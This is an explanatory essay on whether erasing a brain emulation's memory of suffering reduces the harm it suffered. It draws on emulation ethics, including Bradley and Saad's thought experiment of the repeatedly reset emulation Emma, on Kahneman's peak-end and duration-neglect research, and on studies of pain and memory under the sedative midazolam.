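# Does erasing an emulation's memory of its suffering reduce the harm it suffered?

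## Emulations, failed variants and three ways to erase a memory

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works. Nobody has built one of a human being, but philosophers discuss the ethics of emulations because a model that works the way a brain works might also feel what the owner of that brain would feel, including pain and fear. An emulation would also be software, so the people running it could save its state, edit it, remove part of its memory, or restart it from an earlier point, which no doctor can do to a patient. If an experiment made an emulation suffer, they could afterwards erase its memory of the episode. It is hard to say whether that would reduce the harm or only remove the record of it.

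Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist turned Oxford philosopher, discussed a version of this problem in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* in 2014. A human emulation might volunteer for very painful or even lethal experiments, on the understanding that the operators would delete the suffering copy and replace it with a backup. Sandberg left open whether that would be moral. Current views on self-experimentation rule it out because they treat some acts as never acceptable for the sake of science, but he noted that people's ideas of unacceptable suffering and risk have changed before. Medicine already has a milder form of the problem, because the sedative midazolam can leave patients with no memory of a procedure they were awake for.

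### What an emulation is

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulations from simulations. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs, by any mechanism. An emulation does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write much like the diarist, but when asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory itself or report that it has none. A memory in an emulation is therefore a definite part of the model. Operators could in principle locate and remove it, and the emulation would then sincerely say that it remembered nothing.

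By September 2025, researchers had mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, but no method could record every signal from nearly every neuron at once in any animal. The Allen Institute, an American brain research centre, estimated that a human emulation was likely a few decades away.

We also don't know whether an emulation would have experiences. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, relays an objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware, such as the way neurons convert information back and forth between electrical and chemical form. If so, a model would have to copy the brain in much finer detail than supporters of emulation suppose, and a less detailed one might feel nothing.

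Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a rule for acting under this uncertainty, which he calls a principle of analogy. People should assume that any emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it correspondingly. A researcher who would not pinch a live mouse's tail without good reason should not do it to an emulated mouse either, and may have to give the emulated mouse virtual painkillers. Sandberg offers the principle as a precaution. He told Live Science that he expected no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. Describing an emulation as frightened or grieving relies on the principle's assumption. If software feels nothing, there is no felt suffering for an erasure to reduce.

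### Why an edited emulation might suffer

Researchers who had a working emulation would want to change it. They might try to improve its memory, speed up its learning or reduce its need for sleep. An edited copy of an emulation is a *variant*. A *run* is one period when an emulation or variant is active, and a *snapshot* is a saved state from which the operators can restart it.

Some variants would probably turn out badly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have not settled which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Current models mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole populations of neurons respond and strongly affects mood and alarm. Engineers who edit a system they understand so incompletely will not always know what else they have changed. Sandberg expects that flawed early scans could also produce brain-damaged emulations,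 which their makers would have a duty to look after. He argues that if it would be wrong to let a human in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. BioEdge quotes his worry that laboratories could end up with many emulation "patients" and no realistic prospect of a cure.

A variant's suffering could also go unnoticed. Chomanski summarises a line of argument from the philosophers Sander Beckers, Thomas Metzinger and John Basl that researchers may cause suffering through engineering errors and not know there is anything to stop, because they cannot tell when an artificial mind becomes conscious or what its consciousness is like. Suffering is easier to detect in an emulation of a human being than in other artificial minds, because the engineers can ask the emulation whether it is in pain. But they might not think to ask, and a bad edit could damage its speech or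 understanding.

### The story of Emma

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) contains the fullest thought experiment about a mind that its makers repeatedly edit and reset. In 2080, a company named OpenMind builds a composite emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she has hardly any coherent thoughts. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and after another million or so it becomes consistent and coherent.

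The company then tests and reshapes her values. It stages situations without telling her they are staged. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It regularly erases her memory even when she has done what it wanted. Her performance drops after about a hundred subjective years (years as she experiences them), so the company keeps returning her to earlier, fresher states. She does much office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting back after a nice holiday. A largely automated process rids her of unwanted thoughts by repeatedly causing stress, anxiety or fear until she stops thinking them. Later the engineers put her through exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold.

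This last stage takes some ten million subjective years and just under two years of clock time. If a single run went at that pace, an hour of fear would fit into less than a thousandth of a second, and no engineer could step in. (The story leaves open whether the years add up across several runs.)

OpenMind erases Emma's memories to keep her manageable and rolls her back to keep her productive, never for her own sake. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her, including deception, brainwashing and the infliction of suffering. They don't discount the suffering she has forgotten, though they offer no argument that forgotten suffering counts. They count emotionally painful memories as one form of her suffering, alongside painful stimuli and states of confusion. On that view, erasing a painful memory could do Emma some good, because the memory would no longer hurt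 her. The painful stimulus that caused the memory counts separately, and it is harder to say whether erasure can reduce that harm.

The scenario is deliberately extreme, and Bradley and Saad do not offer it as a forecast of how people will typically treat emulations. Their argument doesn't require certainty that Emma is conscious. They think it would be reasonable to give at least even odds that she is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests match an ordinary human being's. Even at 1 per cent, they argue, the company would have to justify what it does to her.

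Preventing the suffering would be better than erasing the memory of it, but Bradley and Saad doubt that prevention would be reliable. A company could monitor an emulation for states that accompany pain in humans, but an altered mind may spend much of its time in states that no human brain has been in. The company could also disable the emulation's pain system, but this would probably impair the emulation in other ways. And the company's commercial interest is in preventing the appearance of suffering, which is easier than preventing the suffering itself.

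### Two kinds of memory, two kinds of amnesia

Suppose the engineers are more conscientious than OpenMind. They edit a copy of an emulation, hoping it will learn faster. The edit has an effect none of them foresaw, and the variant spends some subjective hours in terror before they notice and stop the run. They regret this and consider erasing the variant's memory of it.

The memory to be erased could be explicit or implicit. Explicit memory is what a person can consciously recall and report, such as who was at a wedding. Implicit memory is learning that affects feeling or behaviour without recall, such as a cyclist's balance or a conditioned fear of dogs in someone who cannot remember being bitten. Henry Molaison, an American, could form almost no lasting explicit memories after brain surgery in 1953. He still got better from day to day at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror,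 though the task seemed new to him each day.

Molaison is the best-known case of *anterograde amnesia*, the inability to form new memories. *Retrograde amnesia* is the loss of existing memories. A blow to the head often causes both. Someone who wakes after a car crash may not remember the drive before it, and may later remember little of the first hours in hospital. Both terms usually refer to explicit memory, and a patient with either condition may keep skills and fears whose origin they cannot recall.

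### Blocked encoding, selective deletion and rollback

*Blocked encoding* stops a lasting memory from forming while the experience goes on. It amounts to a temporary anterograde amnesia, and the nearest human case is sedation with midazolam. In an emulation, engineers might do it by freezing the strengths of the connections between neurons, which normally change with use. The subject may still follow the experience from moment to moment, as someone can follow a conversation they will have forgotten by morning. Freezing every connection would stop the subject from learning anything, while blocking only explicit memory could still let a conditioned fear form.

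Engineers have to set up blocked encoding before or during the episode. It is too late to do that for the terrified variant, so they can only choose between the two methods that work afterward.

*Selective deletion* removes the memory of one episode and leaves the rest of the mind in place. No human has undergone it. Retrograde amnesia after an injury has the most similar result, but the loss isn't limited to a single chosen event. Some researchers have tried to target individual memories, using evidence that a memory becomes temporarily unstable after a person recalls it. They have asked patients to recall a traumatic event and given them propranolol, a blood pressure drug, to weaken the memory's emotional force. The results are mixed, and the patients still know what happened to them.

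Engineers could erase a memory more precisely from an emulation, though perhaps not perfectly. They could compare the current variant with a snapshot from before the run and list every difference, but they could not tell from the list which differences came from the terror and which came from everything else the variant learned in the same hours. If they remove too little, the variant may forget what happened but still feel the fear. It may also keep beliefs it formed because of the episode, such as that the engineers are dangerous, without knowing why it holds them. If they remove too much, they also erase things unrelated to the episode.

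*Rollback* means ending the run and starting again from a snapshot made before the episode. The engineers do not need to know where any memory is stored. Everything since the snapshot is lost, including the explicit memory of the terror, the implicit fear, and whatever the variant learned or enjoyed in that time. Using a snapshot from before the edit also removes the fault, but a snapshot from after the edit still contains it, so the terror may happen again.

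The nearest human case is again retrograde amnesia, in the form that erases a whole period rather than a single event. The likeness is loose, because an accident victim's brain went through the accident and carries the damage, while the restored state never went through the run. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who write that the manager of a simulated world could "change the past by going back to a save point". Going back doesn't undo the first run, though it might look that way to the world's inhabitants. The computer did carry out that run, the engineers remember it, and if the variant was conscious, somebody was terrified. Whether the restarted mind is the one that was terrified is a separate dispute.

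### Three questions about an erasure

When the engineers ask whether erasing the memory would help, they could mean any of three things, and the answers may differ.

They may be asking about *felt suffering*, the suffering that occurs during the episode. For this variant, that means the hours of terror, which are over by the time anyone deletes or restores anything, so neither method can make them milder. Erasure could reduce the harm of those hours only if the badness of a past experience depends partly on what happens later, such as whether anyone remembers it. That is a claim about value, which the engineers could not test by examining the variant. Blocked encoding also raises a factual question, because whatever stops the memory from forming might also dull the experience while it lasts.

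Or they may mean *later suffering*, the distress and lasting damage that result from the episode, whether or not the subject recalls it. The variant might have flashbacks, dread the next run, or startle at small things without being able to say why. Erasure is most obviously useful here. A selective deletion could end the flashbacks but not the startling. After a rollback to a snapshot from before the edit, the mind that resumes would have neither.

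The engineers may also have *wronged* the variant. Bradley and Saad use "harm" for damage to someone's interests, broadly understood, and they assume that harming someone without justification wrongs them. They also allow that one person can wrong another without harming them, for example by exposing them to an undue risk that does no damage. So if the engineers' edit was reckless, they wronged the variant, and would have done so even if it had turned out content. If they took every reasonable care and had a good enough reason, the terror harmed the variant, but they may not have wronged it.

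Making amends for a wrong does not undo it. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's example of a man who steals a thousand dollars from a colleague or punches her in the nose. Even if he returns the money, or gives her something she thinks was worth the punch, he has still wronged her. Erasing an emulation's memory also comes after the act, but the colleague knows what happened and can refuse what she is offered. An emulation's mental states, as Sandberg puts it in a passage that Chomanski quotes, "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". The engineers could erase the variant's memory without its agreement, and the variant might never find out.

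Sandberg's volunteer consents beforehand to a painful experiment because a backup will take over. If that choice was free and informed, the volunteer may have given up any complaint against the experimenters, but the copy in the experiment still goes through all of the pain.

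## Suffering as it is felt and as it is remembered

Engineers who want to know how bad the variant's hours of terror were could record its distress during the run or ask it afterwards. In humans, the two methods often give different results, and psychologists have measured the difference in some detail. Erasing the variant's memory of the run removes the basis for its later answer but doesn't change the record made during the run.

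### Experienced, remembered and total utility

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997). In modern economics, "utility" is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who made the word famous, used it to mean pleasure and pain. *Back to Bentham?* argues that researchers can measure utility in Bentham's sense, and that people's choices are sometimes a poor guide to it.

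*Experienced utility* is how good or bad an experience is, measured moment by moment while it lasts. Its value at a single moment is *instant utility*, which researchers can estimate from immediate reports or from bodily signs such as facial expressions. *Remembered utility* is how good or bad the person later judges the experience to have been. (Kahneman and his co-authors also use "experienced utility" as an umbrella term for both, but the narrower sense keeps them apart.) *Total utility* is the value of the whole episode. Anyone who has the moment-by-moment record can calculate it by fixed rules, even if the person remembers nothing.

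They illustrate the gap with a man who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other shocks him when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, so the shock evidently hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten it and is equally willing to use either toaster. Neither his choices nor his memories show any difference between the two, but his mornings with the faulty one are worse. An emulation that its operators kept rolling back would be in much the same position, entering the same painful test each time without dread.

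To get total utility, Kahneman and colleagues add up the moments. If u(t) is the instant utility at time t, the total utility of an episode that lasts from time 0 to time T is

U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

With one reading a minute, that is simply the sum of the readings. They prove that this is the right way to rank episodes if and only if three assumptions hold (together with some technical conditions):

- Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged.
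- Making a moment better never makes the total worse.
- If two episodes both improve by the same amount for the same length of time, their ranking stays the same.

The last assumption makes sense only if the readings are evenly spaced, so that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. But people may only be able to say which of two moments was worse, not by how much. For that case, Kahneman and colleagues assume instead that replacing part of an episode with something better in total makes the whole episode better, whatever came before or after. The result is then a sum of rescaled readings, ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where v keeps zero at zero and never gives a worse moment a higher value than a better one.

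Kahneman and colleagues argue that each part of an episode can be valued separately because the record contains feelings rather than activities. For example, a strenuous walk in the afternoon is less appealing to someone who played tennis all morning. If the tennis has made the walk unpleasant, the afternoon's readings will already be lower, so there is no need to correct for the morning again.

The sum also ignores order and date, so an hour of a given pain counts the same whenever it happens. It needs a single scale with a real zero, and Kahneman and colleagues concede that this requirement is likely to fail when the situations being compared are radically different, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. An edited variant raises the same doubt, because the edit may have changed what it feels or how it reports its feelings. The sum would also have to use subjective time,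 or an emulation would appear to suffer less simply because its computer ran faster.

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continually record how intense a person's pleasure was. Plotted over time, the area under the curve would give the person's total happiness. A log of an emulation's internal states might come closer to Edgeworth's machine than any instrument attached to a human, provided the engineers knew which states went with distress.

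Remembering an experience can also affect this total. Kahneman and colleagues allow one outcome to consist of several separate episodes, such as a safari in Kenya followed by evenings of slides and storytelling. The pleasure of remembering the safari counts when the remembering happens. A flashback a week after the variant's run would likewise count as distress in that later week. An erasure that prevents the flashback therefore improves the total for the longer period but doesn't change the readings from the run.

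This follows from the way the measure is built. It cannot by itself refute somebody who thinks that forgotten suffering matters less.

### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

The distinction matters mainly because people don't seem to remember pain accurately, so remembered utility doesn't track the sum. What they remember seems to depend mostly on how intense the pain was. According to the *peak-end rule*, the average of the most intense moment and the final moments predicts how people will later judge an experience. How long the experience lasted makes little or no difference to that judgement, a finding called *duration neglect*.

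Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman found both patterns in 1993 with sixteen short film clips, some pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and some horrible, such as an amputation. Each clip had two versions, one about 45 seconds long and the other about two minutes. Viewers moved a knob to show how they felt while watching and gave an overall rating afterwards. The peak-end average correlated with the overall ratings at .77 for the pleasant clips and .69 for the unpleasant ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Once they took the peak-end average into account, the correlation between rating and length was close to zero.

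In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether such memories could lead people to choose more pain over less. In a short trial, 32 male students at the University of California held one hand in moderately painful 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenters raised the temperature by about one degree without telling them. Half of the students did the short trial first. All of the students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds the average rating was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. Over the extra 30 seconds it fell by 2.65 points, though the water was still unpleasant at the end.

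The experimenters then asked the students which trial they wanted to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, though none would have if they had been trying to minimise their pain. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had dropped by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the 11 who had felt little or no relief. The students also tended to say, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its coldest. On average they knew it had lasted longer, but they didn't use that knowledge. When the experimenters repeated the study without the dial, 24 of 37 new participants chose the long trial.

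Observers make the same mistake about other people's pain. Carol Varey and Kahneman (1992) showed people a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by someone else at five-minute intervals. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less bad than 2, 5, 8, although it is the same series with five more minutes of discomfort added. Engineers who judge a variant's distress log by a quick general impression may make this mistake too. Comparing two logs side by side should help. *Back to Bentham?* reports that people who choose directly between a long and a short series almost always pick the one with less discomfort.

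### Painful procedures in hospital

In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996), Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients rated their pain during the procedure and judged the total afterwards. Their judgements of the total were strongly related to the worst pain and to the pain in the last three minutes. For colonoscopy, the overall rating had a correlation of .67 with the average of those two and .03 with duration, even though the procedures lasted from four minutes to more than an hour.

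The doctors' impressions followed the same pattern. Researchers asked them whether they should have given the patient more anaesthetic, and their answers barely correlated with how long the procedure had lasted (.05).

If the end of a procedure strongly affects how it is remembered, doctors could improve the memory by making the last minutes milder. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tried this in *Memories of colonoscopy*, a randomised trial with 682 patients. For about half of them, the doctor finished the examination and then left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but usually less painful than the examination itself. The patients did not know which group they were in.

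Those who had the longer ending reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale). Over the following years, 53 per cent came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found.

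The trial is better evidence about memory than about total pain. The group with the extended ending had procedures that were, on average, less than a minute longer, and their average pain over the whole procedure was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7). Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for that group and 99 for the other, so total pain was roughly the same in both. For any one patient, though, keeping the instrument in place longer could only add discomfort.

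Almost nine in ten of these patients received midazolam, the sedative that can block memory, mostly in doses of up to 3 milligrams. More than eight in ten received meperidine, an opioid painkiller. The patients filled in the questionnaire after the drugs had worn off, but sedation may still have affected what they remembered, because a memory that never formed would not come back. Sedation probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the doses were similar in both groups and adjusting for them left the difference in ratings unchanged. About one patient in ten had no anaesthetic medication, and duration made little difference to their memories either. In the cold-water experiment, the researchers had screened the volunteers for drug use.

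### How far the findings extend

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results from studies of the peak-end rule. The peak-end average correlated with people's later judgements at .58 (95 per cent confidence interval .49 to .66), while duration had almost no effect. But the plain average across all moments predicted those judgements about as well as the peak-end average did. Similarly, in an earlier trial by Redelmeier and colleagues, average pain correlated with remembered discomfort more closely than either peak or final pain did alone.

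There is also some doubt about whether the end of an experience has a special effect on how people remember it. Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis argued in *Questioning the End Effect* (2016) that people do not inherently give endings extra weight. *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation* reported a randomised trial that added two easier minutes to an exercise test. The worst breathlessness accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in what people recalled, and including how breathless they had been at the end did not improve the prediction.

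The findings differ again for ordinary life over days or weeks. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, compared people's repeated reports of their well-being with their later judgements of it. Peak and end effects depended on how the researchers worded the question and on whether a "peak" meant a single moment, a day or a week. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the influence of the peak and end weakens between three and seven weeks after an event. It also cites data from three national samples in which a duration-weighted average of people's experiences best predicted how they judged a whole day, and how the day ended had little effect.

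Predicting exactly how a variant will remember its terror would therefore be risky. But even an accurate average doesn't measure the total suffering, because an hour at a steady 6 has the same average as a minute at 6.

### A gentler ending, minute by minute

Suppose the engineers record a variant's distress once a minute, on a scale that starts at 0 for no distress, and treat the numbers as amounts they can add together. They could stop the run as soon as they notice the problem, or reduce the distress gradually over two more minutes.

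| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Distress by minute | 4, 6, 8, 8 | 4, 6, 8, 8, 5, 3 |
| Sum | 26 | 34 |
| Average per minute | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Peak-end average | 8 | 5.5 |
| Sum after erasure | 26 | 34 |

The long run contains every minute of the short one, plus two more at 5 and 3, so it has 8 more points of distress. Both runs peak at 8, but the short run ends at 8 and the long run ends at 3, so their peak-end averages are 8 and 5.5. The peak-end rule predicts that the variant will remember the long run as milder. If it had been through both, it might well ask to repeat the long one, as most of the students did.

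The prediction would be the same if the variant remembered the plain average, because the distress in both extra minutes is below the short run's average of 6.5. Adding mild distress to severe distress lowers the average even though it increases the total.

The ranking of the two runs also does not depend on the exact numbers. Adding two neutral minutes to the end of the short run does not, by assumption, change its total. Replacing those minutes with distress of 5 and 3 produces the long run, and because both minutes are now worse, the total cannot be better. The long run therefore cannot be better than the short one, whatever scale the engineers use, unless the gentler ending has some value that the minute-by-minute record leaves out.

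If the engineers then erase the memory, the remembered difference between 8 and 5.5 disappears and the variant, like the man with the toasters, has nothing left to compare. The sums are still 26 and 34. Erasing the memory of the long run would remove the milder memory, even though that run involved more suffering, so the severity of a memory is not a measure of how much the variant suffered.

A doctor who wants to spare a patient a bad memory may be able to change little except the ending. The engineers could instead stop the run after the fourth minute and delete the memory, which would spare the variant both the extra distress and the unpleasant recollection. The gentler ending could still be justified if an abrupt stop left a lasting fear that deletion could not remove, but on the moment-based measure, the two extra minutes would have to prevent more than 8 points of later distress.

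The example also shows why the engineers should be careful about relying on the variant's preference. In medicine, Kahneman and colleagues point out, few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to have a less unpleasant memory. But patients who had been through both versions would generally choose the longer one, and people usually consider a choice based on experience better informed. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that there may be no simple answer about which preference should count. If the engineers later asked the variant which run was better, it would favour the one with more suffering.

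### A holiday and an operation nobody will remember

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes this as a conflict between an "experiencing self", which lives through each moment, and a "remembering self", which looks back and makes the decisions. He uses two thought experiments to show which self people favor.

In one thought experiment, Kahneman asks people whether they would still choose the same holiday if, at the end of it, they would lose all their photographs and take a drug that erased every memory of the trip. He reports that losing the memories greatly lowers the value people put on the holiday, and that some say they would not bother to go.

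In the other, a patient is about to have a painful operation while conscious. The patient will scream and beg the surgeon to stop, then receive a drug that removes all memory of it. Kahneman asked people about this case informally, and his impression was that most were remarkably indifferent to the pain. Some said they didn't care about it at all. He himself pitied the self who would suffer, but no more than he would pity a stranger in pain.

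These reactions are partly consistent with the moment-based measure. Someone who forgets a holiday loses the later pleasure of remembering it, and someone who forgets an operation is spared later distress. Both effects belong in the total for the longer period. The reactions conflict with the measure when people treat the forgotten holiday as worthless or the forgotten agony as harmless. A week-long holiday that was enjoyable throughout still contained a week of pleasure, even if nobody remembers it.

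The answers are weak evidence about how bad forgotten suffering is. Kahneman did not collect them in a controlled study, and the people he asked may have been reporting how much they would dread the operation rather than how much it would hurt. His comparison with a stranger also gives the engineers less of an excuse than it might seem to, because the suffering they are dealing with is already someone else's. People care less about a stranger's pain than about their own, but they don't usually conclude that it hurts the stranger less or that they may inflict it.

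### Objections to adding up moments

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova criticised the moment-based measure in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's "Objective Happiness"* (2005). "Objective happiness" was Kahneman's later name for a person's happiness over a period, calculated from the values of its moments. Alexandrova argued that people who look back and judge an experience differently from how it felt are not always mistaken, because they may have good reasons to revise their view. Someone who enjoyed mocking a colleague at a party may feel ashamed the next day and no longer regard it as a good evening, even though she remembers enjoying it. A measure based only on the feelings of the moment gives no weight to her considered judgement.

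Kahneman could accept much of this. *Back to Bentham?*, which he co-wrote, limits the measure to situations where a separate value judgement has already made pleasure and pain the relevant standard, and it states that not all situations are like this. Unlike the ashamed guest, the cold-water students also seem to have made an error. They gave no reason for preferring the extra half minute, and people generally agree that duration matters once someone draws their attention to it.

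Alexandrova's objection would not make erasure a remedy either. If the variant's later judgement has authority, the engineers would have to hear it. Deleting the memory prevents the variant from making that judgement, which is different from the variant looking back and deciding that the terror was not so bad.

In *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?* (2010), Fred Feldman objects to what goes into the sum. Kahneman had suggested in 1999 that the instant utility of a moment was best understood as the strength of a person's disposition to continue or interrupt the experience. Feldman argues that this disposition is not happiness. A miserable marathon runner may be determined to keep going, and someone perfectly happy in a warm bath may get up to answer the door. In Feldman's own theory, happiness consists in taking pleasure in things, but a person's happiness over a period is still calculated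 from their happiness at each moment. So one can accept his criticism and still add up moments, as long as the readings measure how the person feels. Kahneman and his co-authors had relied mainly on such readings in 1997, when they asked people how much something hurt.

Feldman's distinction matters in practice when an emulation has been edited. Engineers might find it easiest to monitor behaviour and count a minute as bad if the emulation tries to cut it short. But an edit could weaken the emulation's urge to escape without reducing its fear. The log would then record little distress even if the emulation was terrified throughout the run.

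## Pain under midazolam, a sedative that blocks memory

The drug in Kahneman's thought experiment, which removes all memory of an operation that is already over, does not exist. In *Fiddling with memory* (2014), the anaesthetist Andrew Davidson wrote that nobody had yet shown that a drug could erase an established memory in a human. Midazolam comes closest, but it impairs memory only of what happens after a patient receives it. It still provides the best human evidence on blocked encoding, because patients under midazolam are often awake, can say how much something hurts, and remember little or nothing of it the next day.

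### How midazolam works

Midazolam is a benzodiazepine, like Valium. Benzodiazepines act on GABA-A receptors, which are channels in the outer membrane of neurons. When the signalling chemical GABA attaches to one of these receptors, the channel opens and lets in chloride ions, which usually makes the neuron less likely to fire. Midazolam attaches to a different part of the receptor and makes the channel open more often when GABA is present. It does little without GABA, so it strengthens inhibition that the brain is already producing.

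Neurons in many parts of the brain have these receptors, so a single dose calms patients, makes them drowsy and stops them from forming lasting explicit memories. The memory effect probably depends on the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events. *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference* replies to a critic who doubted that midazolam disrupts the hippocampus. It points out that benzodiazepine receptors are densely packed there and cites evidence that midazolam inhibits long-term potentiation, the strengthening of connections between neurons that most researchers think underlies hippocampal memory. Some brain scans of people on low doses show no drop in hippocampal activity, but the paper argues that scans measure neural activity too indirectly to settle the matter.

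Sedated patients can answer a question or follow an instruction, then forget it within minutes. Midazolam seems to interfere mainly with consolidation, the process that turns a new memory into a lasting one, so "blocked encoding" is a slightly loose description of its effect. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, many studies of low-dose anaesthetic drugs have found that people who were conscious and talking could recall nothing later. This is particularly common with endoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the body with a flexible camera. A patient who remembers nothing may therefore have been conscious, so the lack of memory is poor evidence of unconsciousness.

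Midazolam blocks memory but does little to stop pain signals, so doctors usually give a painkiller with it. A local anaesthetic stops the signals from leaving the injured tissue, and an opioid such as fentanyl weakens them in the spinal cord and brain. Midazolam may still make pain easier to bear by making the patient less anxious.

### Memories that already exist

Davidson writes that midazolam and propofol, another common sedative, are highly effective at interfering with memories of events after the dose, but that neither can erase a memory the patient already has. Bulach, Myles and Russnak tested this in a 2005 randomised trial by giving patients midazolam just before general anaesthesia. They found no loss of memory for what had happened before the injection.

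Walter Glannon, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, describes a near exception. A woman who was awake during a biopsy overheard that the tissue was cancerous and became extremely upset. The anaesthetist immediately gave her propofol, hoping to stop the memory from consolidating, and she could not recall the episode afterwards. A single case can't show that the drug was responsible. If it was, it acted on a memory that was only moments old, and nothing suggests that the same dose would have worked hours later.

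Glannon also discusses erasing fear memories that have already been stored. Neurons need to make new proteins to store a fear memory, and to store it again after it is recalled. A drug that blocks protein production, infused into the amygdala (a region central to fear) while the patient recalls the event, might therefore erase the memory. Researchers have tried this only in animals, and Davidson calls the proposal invasive and unproven. Glannon's later *Anesthesia, Amnesia and Recall* (2019) still describes erasing consolidated memories as a theoretical possibility, in contrast to blocking consolidation, which doctors can already do.

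### Pain ratings during sedation

Researchers can study whether midazolam reduces pain as it happens by asking people about the pain before they forget it. In *Effect of Sedation on Pain Perception*, Frölich, Zhang and Ness (2013) randomly assigned 86 healthy volunteers to one of three sedatives (midazolam, propofol or dexmedetomidine) and exposed them to several kinds of experimental pain. Midazolam made heat, cold and electric shocks hurt somewhat more.

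*Midazolam and ketamine produce distinct neural changes in memory, pain, and fear networks during pain* (Vogt, Ibinson and colleagues, 2021) measured pain and memory in the same 26 healthy adults. The researchers set an electrical stimulator on each person's finger to a level the person rated about 7 out of 10 for pain. The volunteers then heard 90 words in a brain scanner and decided whether each one named something alive. A one-second shock followed 30 of the words. Everyone first did the task on saline, which has no effect, and then repeated it with different words on a low dose of midazolam or ketamine, an anaesthetic that also relieves pain. Most came back for a second session with the other drug.

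The next day, the researchers played all the words again, mixed with an equal number of new ones, and asked the volunteers which they remembered hearing. They scored the answers with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

A hit is an old word the volunteer recognises, and a false alarm is a new word the volunteer wrongly claims to have heard. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. Someone who claims to have heard 98 per cent of the old words and 98 per cent of the new ones scores zero, because they cannot tell the two apart.

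| | Average pain rating (0–10) | Words recollected in detail (d′) | Words merely familiar (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saline | 6.8 before midazolam, 6.6 before ketamine | 1.78 | 0.36 |
| Midazolam | 6.7, 6.5, 6.4 in successive blocks | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Ketamine | 5.1, 5.0, 4.9 in successive blocks | 1.55 | 0.31 |

For a volunteer who wrongly claims to remember one new word in ten, a d′ of 1.78 would mean correctly remembering about 69 per cent of the old words, and a d′ of 0.73 would mean about 29 per cent. Midazolam greatly reduced detailed recollection but hardly changed the vaguer sense of having heard a word before.

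Pain hardly changed either. The small drop under midazolam could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.194). Of the 22 people who took midazolam, 12 gave the same pain rating at the end of the drug period as on saline, eight gave a lower one and two a higher one. Participants always received saline first, so some of the drop may reflect their getting used to the shocks. Pain fell much further in the ketamine sessions, which followed the same order. This suggests that the experiment could have detected substantial relief from midazolam.

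The brain scans are harder to interpret. On saline, the task activated regions involved in memory, pain and fear, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between saline and either drug. Vogt and colleagues also measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. Midazolam strengthened 20 of these links and weakened eight. Several of the strengthened links involved the insula, a region that processes pain. Ketamine mostly weakened the links it affected. These results don't measure how much the shocks hurt, but they give no reason to think that midazolam simply shut down the brain's response to pain.

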